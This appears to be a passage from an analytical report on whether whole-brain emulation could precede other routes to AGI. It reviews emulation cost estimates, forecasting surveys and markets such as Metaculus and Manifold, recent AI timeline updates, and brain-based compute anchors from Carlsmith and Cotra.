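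Sandberg and Bostrom accept that emulation "cannot be achieved without some functional understanding", since researchers have to recognise which data are relevant and know what a working model should do. They disagree with Byrnes about how much understanding is needed, and the evidence from animals is mixed. Shiu's fly model made good predictions without a theory of how a fly thinks. The roundworm supports Byrnes, because researchers have not been able to work out what its neurons do from its wiring diagram alone.

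Byrnes's argument also has a gap, because knowing enough to test a model of the hippocampus may not be knowing enough to build an AGI. Engineers can often check a copy by comparing its outputs with the original's, and modellers can describe a neuron's electrical behaviour well without knowing how people reason. But recordings from human brains are so sparse that the builders of an emulation would have very little to compare it with. If a model of a human brain malfunctioned, they would probably have to rely on theory to find the fault. This makes Byrnes's order of events more likely than Hanson's, though not certain.

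If building an emulation requires a good theory of how brains learn, that would also undermine an assumption behind *The Age of Em*. Hanson treats emulations as black boxes that people can copy, pause and speed up but not edit. Builders with such a theory could do much more than that.

### Known rates, unknown distance

Sandberg and Bostrom contrasted emulation with AI, for which they saw no clear measure of the distance to success. With emulation they could make a calculation. They chose a level of detail, counted the parts, multiplied by the arithmetic each part needs, and extended the trend in computer prices until a given budget would pay for the total. For a model of the cells' electrical behaviour, they assumed 10¹⁵ compartments, 1,000 operations per compartment at each step, and 10,000 steps a second:

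10¹⁵ × 10³ × 10⁴ = 10²² FLOP/s

If computing per dollar rose tenfold every 6.4 years, as it had for ordinary computers, $1 million would buy this much computing power in 2068. If it rose tenfold every 3.7 years, as it had for supercomputers, the date would be 2033. The 2033 date wrongly assumes that a petaflop (10¹⁵ FLOP/s) cost $1 million in 2008, when by their own account the machine that reached this speed cost about $100 million. Correcting this adds about seven years. A larger budget would make either date earlier. They concluded that human emulation should be possible before mid-century if this level of detail is enough.

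Nobody knew how detailed an emulation would have to be. On the slower trend, a simple spiking network would be possible in 2042, a model that also tracks the chemistry inside cells in 2087, and a model that follows single molecules in 2201. Most of the workshop's participants expected the right level of detail to lie somewhere between the first two. Forecasters could therefore measure the rate of progress without knowing how much progress was still needed, and the same was true of AI.

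Some of the rates of progress also could not be measured. Computers improve because millions of customers pay for them, and demand for video games funds better virtual worlds. Microscopy and image processing depend on less steady research grants. Hardly anyone outside brain emulation needs some of the other tasks, such as handling huge numbers of tissue blocks and inferring how a synapse behaves from images. Sandberg and Bostrom called these tasks the hardest to forecast.

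Events since then have followed that division. Computing has kept advancing, as the Fudan team's human-scale run showed, but nobody has produced a faithful emulation of an invertebrate, even the worm. In 2008 Sandberg and Bostrom saw no obstacle to attempting one immediately, though they noted that the worm's wiring was known but the electrical properties of its small neurons were not. Some of the delay is due to the field having had little funding. But they also warned that money does less to close gaps in neuroscience than to fix a shortage of microscopes or computers.

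The best-funded attempts to simulate brains are another reason for caution. Henry Markram started the Blue Brain Project at the Swiss university EPFL in 2005, and in 2009 he told an audience that a model of the human brain could be ready within ten years. In 2015 his team published a simulation of about 31,000 neurons from a rat's cortex. A human brain has roughly 2.8 million times as many. By then the European Union had started the Human Brain Project, which grew out of Markram's ideas and was planned to run for ten years on a budget of about €1 billion. Hundreds of neuroscientists signed an open letter in 2014 criticising its aims and management. The project was reorganised around shared computing tools and data, and ended in 2023 without having simulated a human brain.

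These projects show that confident dates from enthusiasts deserve little trust. They are weaker evidence against emulation itself, because neither project scanned a whole brain and copied it. The rat model filled in most of its connections using statistical rules drawn from many animals. Its difficulties suggest that a big computer can't make up for missing biological data, a point Sandberg and Bostrom would have accepted.

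They also considered which technology might mature last. If it were computing, people would see emulations of increasingly complex animals and have years of warning. If it were scanning or neuron models, powerful computers would already exist, and the step from simple animals to humans could be quick. The field now looks more like the second case, although the cost of scanning a human brain would still slow that step. Hanson made a similar prediction in MIT IDE's *Q&A With Robin Hanson* (2016), saying that the change "won't happen soon" but could take only five years once it appears.

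### Hanson's estimate of AI progress

Even if emulation develops slowly, it could come first if other routes to artificial general intelligence are slower. Hanson, an AI researcher from 1985 to 1993, went back to a conference in 2012 and asked colleagues with twenty years' experience how much of the distance from their field's starting point twenty years earlier to human-level ability it had covered. To avoid counting only the successes, he asked about each field as people had defined it at the start of the period.

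Typical answers were 5 to 10%, with no noticeable acceleration. Hanson kept collecting them in *AI Progress Estimate* until 2017. At 10% every twenty years, the remaining 90% would take 180 years, and at 5%, the remaining 95% would take 380. Hanson rounds this to two to four centuries, compared with about one century for emulation. Most of his case for expecting emulation first rests on this comparison.

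The survey was informal. AI Impacts, a group that studies AI forecasts, counts about 15 respondents, and their answers varied widely. A specialist in computer-assisted training said less than 1%. Claire Cardie, who works on language, said 20%, while two experts on constraint satisfaction (finding solutions that meet a set of rules) said computers had matched people twenty years before. A larger survey in 2016 asked a similar question, and extrapolating from all its answers gave about 36 years. AI Impacts also warns that AGI might not need every subfield to reach human level, and might need some that don't exist yet.

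A bigger problem is the assumption that progress, measured this way, is linear. A sum of money that doubles every ten years and reaches its target after a century is less than 1% of the way there after twenty years and only halfway there after ninety. Progress in AI may follow a similar curve if it depends on computing power, which had been growing exponentially.

The straight line looks odd against the roadmap's own figures. Its middle estimate had computing per dollar rising tenfold every 5.6 years. If that is part of what "current rates of progress" means, three centuries of it would multiply computing by about 10⁵³, taking the petaflop machine of 2008 to around 10⁶⁸ FLOP/s. Sandberg and Bostrom estimated that tracking every molecule in a human brain would take 10⁴³ FLOP/s. Someone could answer that computing was never the bottleneck and that AI needed better ideas. That was reasonable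 in 2012 but is much harder to defend now.

Later that year, a neural network trained on graphics processors won the leading image-recognition contest by a wide margin. Researchers then applied the same broad approach, called deep learning, to speech, games and translation, and found that larger networks with more data and computing power usually did better. Answers to Hanson's survey began to reflect the change. In 2016 Henry Kautz estimated that language research had come 10% of the way but saw a noticeable acceleration over the previous five years, and a roboticist reported the same for robotics.

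Kautz's estimate of 10% implied that human-level language was about 180 years away. Within a decade, language models were holding long conversations and writing working software. The most impressive demonstration Hanson saw at the 2012 conference was a program that wrote sentences about simple videos, and human judges rated about 27% of those sentences as true. Ordinary commercial models now describe videos far better.

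In TheBlaze's *When will computers be smarter than humans*, Hanson still gives a long forecast, with a median of roughly 2150 for human-level AI, and says he is pretty sure it won't come in the next thirty years. He notes that every decade since 1950 has had impressive demonstrations, and prefers to track how much is spent on AI compared with human workers. AI's share had long been very low and was rising very slowly. This measure is a sensible check on excitement, but it may give little warning. An AI that can do only part of a job may earn little until it can do the rest, and then its share could rise quickly.

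His scenario would also speed up the arrival of AI that is not based on the brain. In his blog post *Researcher Returns Diminish*, he supposes that such AI is three centuries away, or about twenty doublings of the world economy at present growth, and that emulations arrive halfway, with ten doublings left. He expects an economy of emulated workers to double every month, so the remaining 150 years of AI progress would take ten months. On these assumptions, emulation would be the first AGI and would bring other kinds forward by about 150 years. Most of that speedup depends on the assumption that AI would otherwise take centuries.

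### If scaling stalls

Deep learning overturned the claim that AI software improves slowly, but it did not show that scaling can continue indefinitely. In *A reason to hedge on whole-brain emulation for AGI*, Koene (2024) bases a more modest argument on doubt about whether it can. He starts from an essay by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher who expected AGI soon. Aschenbrenner measured progress in "effective compute", which combines spending, better chips and better algorithms. He estimated that it would grow about 100,000-fold in four years and more than ten-billion-fold over the decade. Moore's law, the long-running improvement in computer chips, had produced gains of 10- to 30-fold a decade at its best.

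Much of this growth can happen only once. Companies can raise spending from millions of dollars to hundreds of billions, but a cluster costing $1 trillion is close to the most the economy could support. If spending then grew only with the economy, at 2% a year, another tenfold rise would take about 116 years. Designers can tailor chips to AI only until the chips are fully specialised. Algorithms should keep improving, but more slowly once most of the available talent is working on them. Aschenbrenner concluded that AGI would probably come by the early 2030s or might be a long way off.

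Koene considers the second possibility, that the largest affordable clusters do not produce AGI. In that case, he argues, further progress will depend on new ideas, many of which may have to come from the brain. The outcome should be clear within a few years, but brain research takes longer than that, so he thinks people who want to hedge should start now. He prefers emulation to neuroscience in general because it forces researchers to study how the brain's algorithms work together and to trace a single thought through real circuits from beginning to end.

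Koene's career is in emulation, so he has a reason to find this persuasive, but the logic is sound. The earlier invented example assumed a 90% chance of a fast world, where machine learning has a 20% chance of producing AGI each year, and a 10% chance of a slow one, where it has a 1% chance. Ten years without AGI would be much more likely in the slow world, so the probability of that world would rise from 10% to about 48%. If emulation's chance stayed at 0.5% a year, the probability that it comes first would rise from about 5% to 17%.

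Slower growth in computing power might also delay emulation less than scaling. Scaling needs more computing power every year, whereas an emulation needs a roughly fixed amount, which the largest AI clusters may already have. Slower progress in AI methods would be a bigger setback for emulation, because tracing neurons depends on those methods.

Still, the hedge supports emulation less than its title suggests. Koene's main reason for the work is the insights it would yield along the way, and developers could use those in other AI without finishing an emulation. If Byrnes is right about how much understanding emulation requires, a stall in scaling would favour brain-inspired AI, and human emulation would still come later.

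## Forecasts of which route comes first

Few people who debate whether emulation or machine learning will produce AGI first have given a probability. The most direct forecasts come from Metaculus, where anyone can earn points for accurate predictions. Its users put the chance that emulation comes first at around 1%. Some expert surveys have much higher figures, mainly because their questions were about something other than AGI.

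### Metaculus

The oldest of these forecasts, Metaculus' *Will human brain emulation be the first successful route*, opened in November 2016. The full rules are in Metaculus' *Brain Emulation Produces First Human AI*, a copy of the question under another title. The answer is yes if someone creates a working, lasting and sane emulation of a human before any other digital system equals or surpasses people at most or all core cognitive abilities. The standard for the other system is close to this report's definition of AGI. If neither exists by the start of 2060, the question resolves as ambiguous, though until October 2018 the rules counted that outcome as a no.

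In October 2024 the forecast on Metaculus was 2%, and a year later it was 1.3%. Related questions on the site include Metaculus' *When will the human brain first be successfully emulated in full* (2019) and *Five years after AGI, will human mind uploading have happened* (2024), by the user will_aldred. Mind uploading means transferring a particular person's mind to a computer, which would in practice require an emulation.

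| Event | Source and date | Forecasters | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emulation is the first human-level digital intelligence | Metaculus, October 2025 | 434 | 1.3% |
| Mind uploading happens before AGI | Metaculus, October 2026 | 92 | 0.5% |
| Mind uploading happens within five years after AGI | Metaculus, October 2026 | 85 | 4.5% |
| First full emulation of a human brain | Metaculus, October 2025 | 173 | Median November 2073 (January 2042 to 2207) |
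| First general AI system | Metaculus, October 2026 | about 1,900 | Median November 2030 (March 2028 to October 2036) |

The ranges in brackets cover the middle half of each forecast, with a quarter of the probability before the first date and a quarter after the second. The last row uses a narrower definition than this report does. It requires a single system that can pass a long Turing test against determined questioners, assemble a model car from instructions, and do well on tests of knowledge and programming. A system might meet these requirements and still be unable to do many jobs.

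The differences between 2%, 1.3% and 0.5% mean little. When an event is this unlikely, an error of one percentage point barely lowers a forecaster's score, so forecasters have little reason to be exact. The Metaculus forecast for uploading soon after AGI has also moved a lot among a small group of forecasters. It was 1.5% in December 2024, with 49 forecasters, and 1% in November 2025, with 76. It then rose to 4.5% with only nine more. Some forecasters may have become more hopeful about what AGI could do for neuroscience, or the newcomers may have been more optimistic than the rest.

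The 2060 deadline probably understates emulation's chances slightly. Emulation would have its best chance if machine learning stalled for decades, but if no AGI of any kind arrived until the 2070s, the question would already have closed without an answer. The 1.3% is therefore best read as the chance that emulation comes first if some kind of AGI arrives before 2060.

### Surveys that asked something else

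In a survey that Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom ran in 2012 and 2013, 46% of the 72 respondents from AGI conferences chose emulation, but none of the 29 leading AI authors did. Both groups were small. Respondents could choose several approaches, so those who chose emulation did not necessarily expect it to come first. They may have thought that work on it would help to build some other kind of AI.

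A more recent survey appears to give emulation a much better chance than Metaculus does. In February and March 2025, Caviola and Saad asked 67 experts what the first "digital mind" would be (*Futures with Digital Minds*, 2025). Respondents divided 100% among four possibilities. The median was 50% for a machine learning system, 15% for a brain simulation, 10% for something else, such as a neuromorphic or quantum system, and 20% for there never being a digital mind.

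However, Caviola and Saad defined a digital mind as a computer system capable of subjective experience, with a capacity for wellbeing roughly equal to a human's or greater. The definition did not include intelligence, so an AGI that could do every office job but felt nothing would not count. Someone might be sure that machine learning will produce AGI in 2030, that no such system will ever be conscious, and that a conscious emulation will follow in 2090. This person would give brain simulation 100% in the survey and 0% on Metaculus.

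The other answers suggest that some respondents did think this way. The median estimate that a brain simulation could be conscious in principle was 88%, compared with 70% for a machine learning system, and 89% of respondents thought digital minds were unlikely to arrive before AGI. Much of the 15% therefore presumably covers futures in which AGI already exists and emulation is only the first conscious machine. One respondent wrote that emulations would come first only if attempts to create digital minds with machine learning stalled, and another wrote that AI could help emulation arrive sooner.

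Caviola and Saad recruited partly through research groups that study digital minds, and they warn that their sample probably contains too many people who find such minds likely or important. This could bias the 15% in either direction, because people who take conscious computers seriously may be more willing to believe in emulation but also more willing to believe that a language model could be conscious.

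*Practitioner forecasts of technological progress in biostasis* (McKenzie, Cerullo and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of people who work in biostasis, the preservation of people after death in the hope that later technology can revive them. Of the 46 people invited, 22 answered between April and June 2025. Fourteen of them (64%) expected emulation to be the first method of revival to become available. On average, they gave emulation a 62% chance of ever being technically able to revive someone preserved by 2025.

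Those figures compare emulation with repairing a frozen body, either cell by cell or molecule by molecule, and not with AI. McKenzie and colleagues also told respondents to assume that any of these technologies that could ever be practical had already had time to develop, so the 62% doesn't apply to a particular date. Several of the paper's authors work for companies or organisations that preserve bodies or brains, and they acknowledge that practitioners are likely to be optimistic. The survey is useful evidence that people who have thought about revival find emulation the least implausible way to do it, but it is not evidence of whether emulation will precede AGI.

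### Where the date 2064 comes from

Writers often quote 2064 as the median date for human emulation. The figure probably comes from Sandberg's 2014 paper, *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*. Writers sometimes credit it to Sandberg and Bostrom's 2008 report, but that report gives separate dates for each level of detail and no single median.

A Monte Carlo model deals with uncertainty by repetition. For each uncertain quantity, the computer picks a value at random from a plausible range, works out what would follow, and records the result. After thousands of runs, the results form a probability distribution. Sandberg's uncertain quantities include how much computing an emulation needs, how much money is available to pay for it, and how quickly scanning and neuroscience advance. In simplified form, each run produces a date:

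T = max(T_computing, T_scanning, T_neuroscience)

Here T_computing is the first year in which the budget can buy enough computing power, and the other two are the years in which scanning and neuroscience are good enough. Emulation becomes possible in the latest of these three years, so a forecast based on one technology is usually too early. If each of the three technologies had an even chance of being ready by 2050, and they were independent, the chance of having all three by then would be one in eight. Sandberg allowed for some links between them, which would raise this figure.

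In the runs where emulation arrived early, a fairly simple model of the brain was usually enough. When it arrived late, the cause was more often a lack of affordable computers. When scanning or neuroscience came last, computers had sometimes become far more powerful than a single emulation required. The first emulation could then run very fast, or thousands of copies could follow almost immediately.

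Sandberg's model seems to have two sets of results. In *Computing Cost Floor Soon*, on Overcoming Bias, Hanson quotes Sandberg as giving a 25% chance of emulation before 2047, 50% before 2059 and 75% before 2074. An AI-generated abstract of Sandberg's paper mentions 2064 instead of 2059. The copy on the Future of Humanity Institute's website is version 1.2, so the likeliest explanation is that Sandberg revised the model and the median moved by five years.

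Whichever version people use, they tend to omit that the 50% applies only "if it ever arrives", so it excludes runs in which emulation never succeeds. If 20% of runs fail, emulation reaches an even chance overall when 62.5% of the runs that eventually succeed have done so, because 0.8 × 0.625 = 0.5. With the dates Hanson quotes, this happens in about 2066 instead of 2059.

Hanson mainly objects to Sandberg's assumption about the price of computing. Sandberg assumed that this price, relative to the most money an emulation project could ever raise, would fall towards a fixed floor and nearly reach it by about 2040. If the project in a run could not afford enough computing by then, it probably never could. If prices kept falling instead, more runs would eventually succeed, making emulation more likely overall. The conditional median might also move later, because many of the extra successes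 would come late.

The model may also omit requirements that nobody has thought of. Alstott (2014), in *Will We Hit a Wall*, pointed out that most forecasts of emulation cover only a fraction of the technologies it depends on, and that slow progress in any of the others could delay emulation. In the example above, adding a fourth technology with an even chance of being ready by 2050 would halve the chance of success by then, from one in eight to one in sixteen. Possible omissions include glia and the chemical signals that travel outside synapses.

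Eth, Foust and Whale (2013) reached a similar date by reasoning about scenarios. In *The prospects of whole brain emulation within the next half-century*, they considered whether emulation could exist by 2063. They thought this depended mostly on whether engineers could build tiny probes to collect data inside living brains, and on whether the people involved would cooperate or compete. Of their four scenarios, they judged the most likely to be one in which people achieve emulation and use it fairly cooperatively. Eth has since become much more pessimistic about emulation arriving before other forms of AGI.

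### Dates from people in the field

In May 2023, the Foresight Institute, a nonprofit that supports emerging technologies, brought thirty researchers together near Oxford to discuss emulation and AI safety. The institute's *2023 Whole Brain Emulation Workshop* (2023) describes an informal poll on whether AGI would arrive within 2, 5, 10 or 20 years. The answers varied, but participants increasingly thought short timelines were plausible. The organisers published no percentages, so the poll can't be compared directly with other forecasts.

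The speakers disagreed much more about when emulation itself would arrive. Robert McIntyre, who runs the brain preservation company Nectome, discussed uploading a human brain within five years, or by 2028. He thought a team could scan every synapse in a brain within a year for less than $100 million, and that the kind of neural network behind language models could learn to interpret the result. Hanson suggested the age of emulations could begin sometime in the next century. A working group that wanted to include glia and signals outside synapses expected a complete model to take 50 years.

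McIntyre's date now looks very unlikely. More than three years later, researchers have not yet mapped a whole mouse brain, let alone a human one. Some more recent statements are also optimistic, but much vaguer. Schons, in Asimov Press, puts human emulation some time in the next few decades. Muir (2026), writing for the Allen Institute in *How far are we from a human brain simulation*, says that scientists could recreate the brain function of a small animal in the next several years, and that human emulation "might happen in our lifetime". Both statements are compatible with Metaculus' median of 2073, and with a date decades earlier.

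A market on Manifold, a site where people bet with play money, is more precise but no more reliable. Prices in *Before what year will a human brain (mind) be successfully uploaded* imply a 34% chance by 2040 and 52% by 2050. The market counts an upload only if a reputable institution announces that a person's memories, personality and consciousness are running on a computer. Despite this strict definition, its median is more than twenty years earlier than Metaculus'. Only six people had traded on it, so a single enthusiast could account for most of the difference.

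### How soon forecasters expect AGI

Whether emulation can come first depends at least as much on when other AI will reach AGI, and forecasts of that date have moved much earlier. Some of the earliest dates come from the AI Futures Project, the research group that wrote the "AI 2027" scenario. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, November 2026) predicted that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 unless there was a substantial deliberate slowdown. The term roughly means AI good enough that a company would rather rely entirely on automated researchers than employ the world's best human researchers without any AI.

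They also gave a 35–65% chance that AI would be better than the top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. This is a stricter standard than AGI, so their probability for AGI by the same date should be at least as high.

Daniel Kokotajlo's forecast had changed quickly. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), his median for AI that could replace a company's human programmers moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported only slightly shorter timelines. Kokotajlo, whose timelines were the shortest in the group, then gave even odds of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029.

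The main reason for the change in November was a report from METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do. METR estimated that the AI company Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as it had historically, and guessed that AI itself was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues concluded that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Even their fastest August forecast had given less than a 4% chance of such a speedup so soon. Several simple extrapolations then gave dates for the superhuman researcher between mid-2027 and mid-2028.

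The forecast moved this much mainly because of one piece of evidence, so it could move back. METR's range for the overall acceleration was 1.3 to 3, and Lifland and colleagues acknowledge that they published quickly and may have made modelling errors, though they doubt that any would overturn their conclusions. But even if their forecast is several years too early, emulation has little time. On Schons's optimistic estimate, mapping a mouse brain would take five years from the start of a funded project. A human emulation would require scanning far more tissue and building a working model, so it could hardly come first if AGI arrived in 2028, or even in 2030.

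Nearly all of emulation's chance of coming first must therefore lie in futures where AGI takes much longer. Metaculus' users put the chance that the first general AI system arrives after October 2036 at about 25%. If all of the 1.3% falls within those cases, emulation comes first in about one in twenty of them. The figure is rough, because the two forecasts come from different dates and use different definitions, but it shows that Metaculus' users don't think emulation is likely to come first even if machine learning is slow.

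### Why emulation might come decades after AGI

The Metaculus median for human emulation is 43 years later than the one for general AI. This gap is puzzling, because an AGI could work on emulation too, without breaks or funding delays. The site's users expect superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, about 28 months after the first "weakly general" AI system, which has a median date of September 2027. If superintelligence exists in the early 2030s, it is not obvious why emulation would take until the 2070s.

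Part of the gap may arise because different people made the forecasts at different times. The emulation question has been open since June 2019 and has less than a tenth as many forecasters as the one about general AI. In 2020 the site's median for AGI was around 2070, and some of the emulation forecasts may date from then. The forecasts are also not fully consistent with each other, since adding 28 months to September 2027 puts superintelligence at about January 2030, ten months before the median for general AI. Medians from separate questions need not add up exactly, but someone answering all of them together would probably have noticed the discrepancy.

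In the October 2025 emulation forecast, a quarter of the probability fell before January 2042, about 16 years away. The second quarter was spread over the following 32 years, and the third over more than 130. This spread would make sense if forecasters thought that emulation might come fairly soon, perhaps with AGI's help, but could otherwise take a very long time.

An invented example shows how this could produce a median in the 2070s. In the example, AGI arrives in 2030 and has a 40% chance of leading to emulation between 2035 and 2055, with each year equally likely. In the other 60% of cases, emulation turns out to be much harder or hardly anyone wants it, and from 2055 onwards it has a 1% chance of arriving each year. The median date is then 2073, even though any given year between 2035 and 2055 is about four times as likely as 2073 itself.

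There are good reasons to give the slow cases a lot of weight. Some of the work must be done in laboratories, where faster thinking helps only up to a point. Demand for emulations may also be weak once AGI exists. At the Foresight workshop, Jacob Cannell argued that emulated workers would make economic sense only if they cost no more than AGI. If machine learning has produced cheap artificial workers, the main reason left to emulate people would be their wish to survive or live longer, and governments might restrict the experiments this would require.

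Metaculus' users also seem to expect less upheaval after AGI than the AI Futures Project does. Thirty-five forecasters expected the world economy to be growing by about 7.4% a year five years after AGI. That is more than twice its usual rate in recent decades, but it doesn't suggest that AI would complete a century of research in a few years. Another forecast, with 168 forecasters, put the chance of human extinction within the same five years at only 1%, so extinction doesn't explain the long wait for emulation.

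The forecasts remain somewhat inconsistent. If AGI arrives in November 2030, the five-year question implies a 4.5% chance of uploading by late 2035. The other forecast gives full emulation a 25% chance by January 2042, so the probability would have to rise by about 20 percentage points in just over six years. It seems more likely that the 85 people who answered one question disagree with the 173 who answered the other than that both forecasts are right, though an AGI might spend its first five years building better scanners and studying brains, and produce results only after that.

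An earlier forecast date for emulation does not necessarily make it more likely to arrive before other AGI. If the Metaculus forecasts are roughly right, at most about one percentage point of the 25% chance of emulation before 2042 can come from futures where it arrives first. Nearly all the rest must come from futures where AGI already exists and may help develop emulation. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* therefore asks when emulation could arrive relative to superintelligence, which is more informative than the calendar year.

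### If no other AGI exists by 2053

A forecast that assumes AGI does not arrive can separate emulation's own prospects from AGI's. Seven people had traded on Manifold's *Conditional on no AGI, will a human brain be uploaded before 2053*, which gave a 38% chance that someone would scan a human brain and make a copy that appeared to behave like one, provided no other human-level AI had been created first.

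Eth, who was one of them, put the chance at about 2.5%. He estimated a 1% chance that emulation would come first and arrive by 2053, and a 60% chance of AGI by that date. The 2.5% is the 1% divided by the remaining 40% chance of no AGI. Over all time, he gave emulation about a 3% chance of arriving before any other kind of AGI, mostly on longer timelines. These estimates are close to Metaculus's. Among futures with AGI by 2053, his figures imply that emulation comes first in about 1.7%.

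Eth was once much more optimistic. He credited Byrnes with explaining many of the reasons he changed his mind, and shares Byrnes's view that the knowledge needed for an emulation could produce brain-inspired AGI first.

The gap between 38% and 2.5% matters less for the order of arrival than it appears to. Combined with Eth's 40% chance of no AGI by 2053, the market price would imply a 15% chance that emulation comes first by then, more than ten times his own estimate. But 40% now looks high. If the chance of no AGI by 2053 is only 10%, the same price implies a 3.8% chance that emulation comes first. Someone can therefore be quite hopeful about emulation as a technology and still think it very unlikely to arrive before AGI.

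The condition is also hard to imagine properly. AGI might be absent in 2053 because AI methods had stalled, in which case tracing neurons would probably be slower too. Or it might be absent because governments had banned it but left brain research alone, in which case emulation would face far fewer obstacles. A trader should weigh these possibilities, but could easily just guess whether emulation seems feasible by 2053 in an ordinary future. Even the best forecasters have little practice with such questions. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, reports that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best human forecasters on ordinary questions, but lists conditional forecasts among the remaining challenges.

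Most of these estimates will not be tested in time to be useful. If AGI arrives before 2053, nobody will find out whether 38% or 2.5% was closer, because both estimates are conditional on AGI not arriving by then. Metaculus does not plan to settle its question about the date of emulation until 2300. We could learn which route comes first within a few years if the AI Futures Project is right. But if emulation did not come first, that would be only slight evidence that 1.3% was a better estimate than 15%, because a forecaster who gave emulation a 15% chance would still have put 85% on that outcome.

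## Using the brain to estimate how much computing AGI needs

Many AGI forecasts have used the human brain as a benchmark without assuming that anyone will copy one. The brain is the only known system that can do everything an AGI must do. If forecasters can estimate how much computing it performs and how quickly computers are improving, they can estimate when machines will match that amount of computing.

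The roboticist Hans Moravec made an early forecast in *Mind Children* (1988). He started from the retina, the layer of cells at the back of the eye, because researchers understood its computations better than those of any other part of the brain. Scaling up from the retina, he estimated that the whole brain performs about 10¹³ operations per second. Yudkowsky (2021), in the critical essay *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, recounts that Moravec expected supercomputers to reach this speed, and human-level AI to exist, by about 2010. The petaflop supercomputer of 2008 was already a hundred times faster than Moravec's estimate for the brain, but nobody had built an AGI.

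In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), the inventor Ray Kurzweil estimated that matching the brain's functions would take about 10¹⁶ calculations per second, and that uploading a particular person would take about 10¹⁹. Carlsmith (2020) points out in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* that Kurzweil and Hans Moravec both knew a fast computer would also need the right software. Moravec thought the pace of progress depended on computing power, while Kurzweil devoted a chapter to the software.

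### The brain's useful work

Carlsmith, a philosopher by training, wrote his report for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation now called Coefficient Giving. He consulted more than 30 experts and considered four ways to estimate how many FLOP/s would be enough to do what the brain does.

His "mechanistic" method counts the brain's signals. A human brain has roughly 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, each of which receives a spike somewhere between once every ten seconds and twice a second. If it takes between 1 and 100 operations to work out the effect of one spike, the low and high estimates are roughly:

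10¹⁴ × 0.1 × 1 = 10¹³ FLOP/s

10¹⁵ × 1 × 100 = 10¹⁷ FLOP/s

Moravec's "functional" method takes the computing power that computers need to do the job of one part of the brain, such as the retina or part of the visual cortex, and scales it up to the whole brain. Carlsmith gives this method less weight because nobody is sure what the visual cortex is doing and the retina may be unlike the rest of the brain.

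The "limit" method uses physics to set a ceiling. By Landauer's principle, erasing one bit of information at body temperature takes at least 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules. A brain runs on about 20 watts, so it can erase at most about 7 × 10²¹ bits per second. If every operation erases at least one bit, the brain can't do more than that many operations per second. Carlsmith doesn't think the argument is conclusive, but several of the experts were confident in it. He only briefly discusses the "communication" method, which starts from how much information the brain's parts can send each other.

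Carlsmith concludes that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is more likely than not to be enough, with less than a 10% chance that more than 10²¹ FLOP/s is required. An AI might do the same work more efficiently than the brain, so neither figure is an estimate of the minimum. He also warns that the experts he spoke to may have leaned towards low numbers.

Much of the disagreement among experts arises because some start with simple models of neurons that have worked reasonably well and want evidence before adding anything, while others start with the full complexity of the cell and want evidence before leaving anything out. Neuroscience can't yet settle the matter. In one experiment that Carlsmith describes, researchers applied the standard methods of neuroscience to a simulated computer chip from the 1970s. Although they could observe and alter every part of the chip, they could not work out how it processed information.

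### Why a detailed emulation needs far more

The detailed emulation described earlier needs about 1.4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s, which is 14,000 times Carlsmith's central figure of 10¹⁵. Not updating idle synapses would close some of the gap, but tracking the neurons' voltages would still take about 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. Reaching 10¹⁵ would also require simpler neuron models.

An AGI can use simpler neurons, or none, as long as it can do the intellectual work. An emulation has to reproduce the dynamics of a particular brain, so its builders can leave out a detail only if they know that the omission won't change the brain's behavior. Similarly, simulating an old pocket calculator transistor by transistor takes thousands of operations for every sum, though a modern chip can add the same two numbers in one. Yudkowsky accepts that uploading a person might require simulating the flow of neurotransmitters, the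 chemicals that carry signals across synapses, but he finds it absurd to think that general intelligence requires this. The estimates of 10¹⁹ and 10¹⁵ are therefore compatible.

### From the brain to a date

In 2020, ten chips costing about $10,000 each could supply 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. If Carlsmith was right, hardware fast enough to run an AGI was already cheap, but the software was missing. In machine learning, developers produce software by training it, which takes far more computing than running it. Carlsmith gives the example of an image classifier that uses about 10¹⁰ operations per picture but took about 10¹⁹ to train.

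His colleague Ajeya Cotra therefore tried to estimate the cost of training. *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra, 2020) predicted when developers could afford to train "transformative AI", meaning AI with at least as much impact as the Industrial Revolution. Transformative AI is not quite the same as AGI, because machines could transform the economy without being able to do nearly every kind of cognitive work.

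In the main calculation, Cotra raises Carlsmith's estimate of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s to 10¹⁶, assuming that AI designs in 2020 were somewhat less efficient than the brain. A model of this size would have about 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) if its ratio of computation to parameters matched that of existing neural networks. Larger models need more training examples, and Cotra uses past machine learning results to estimate how many this one would need.

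The length of each example matters too. Cotra's "effective horizon" is the amount of experience needed to tell whether a change has made the model better or worse. For predicting the next word it may be about a second, but for learning to carry out long projects it could be months or years. The total is:

training FLOP = (FLOP per second of experience) × (seconds per example) × (number of examples)

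With a horizon of about nine hours, or 3 × 10⁴ seconds, and one example per parameter for simplicity, this gives:

10¹⁶ × (3 × 10⁴) × (3 × 10¹⁴) ≈ 10³⁵ FLOP

Cotra was very unsure about the horizon, so she considered short, medium and long versions. She added three other hypotheses, or "anchors", and gave each a weight. The table combines her weights with typical values from a summary by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI.

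| Anchor | Assumption about training | Typical training FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | Comparable to a person's development to age 32, adjusted upwards | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Short horizon | Brain-sized network, up to 17 minutes per example | 10³² | 20% |
| Genome | As many parameters as the human genome has bytes, years per example | 10³³ | 10% |
| Medium horizon | Brain-sized network, 17 minutes to 12 days per example | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
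| Long horizon | Brain-sized network, 12 days to 32 years per example | 10³⁷ | 15% |
| Evolution | As much computing as all nervous systems since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |

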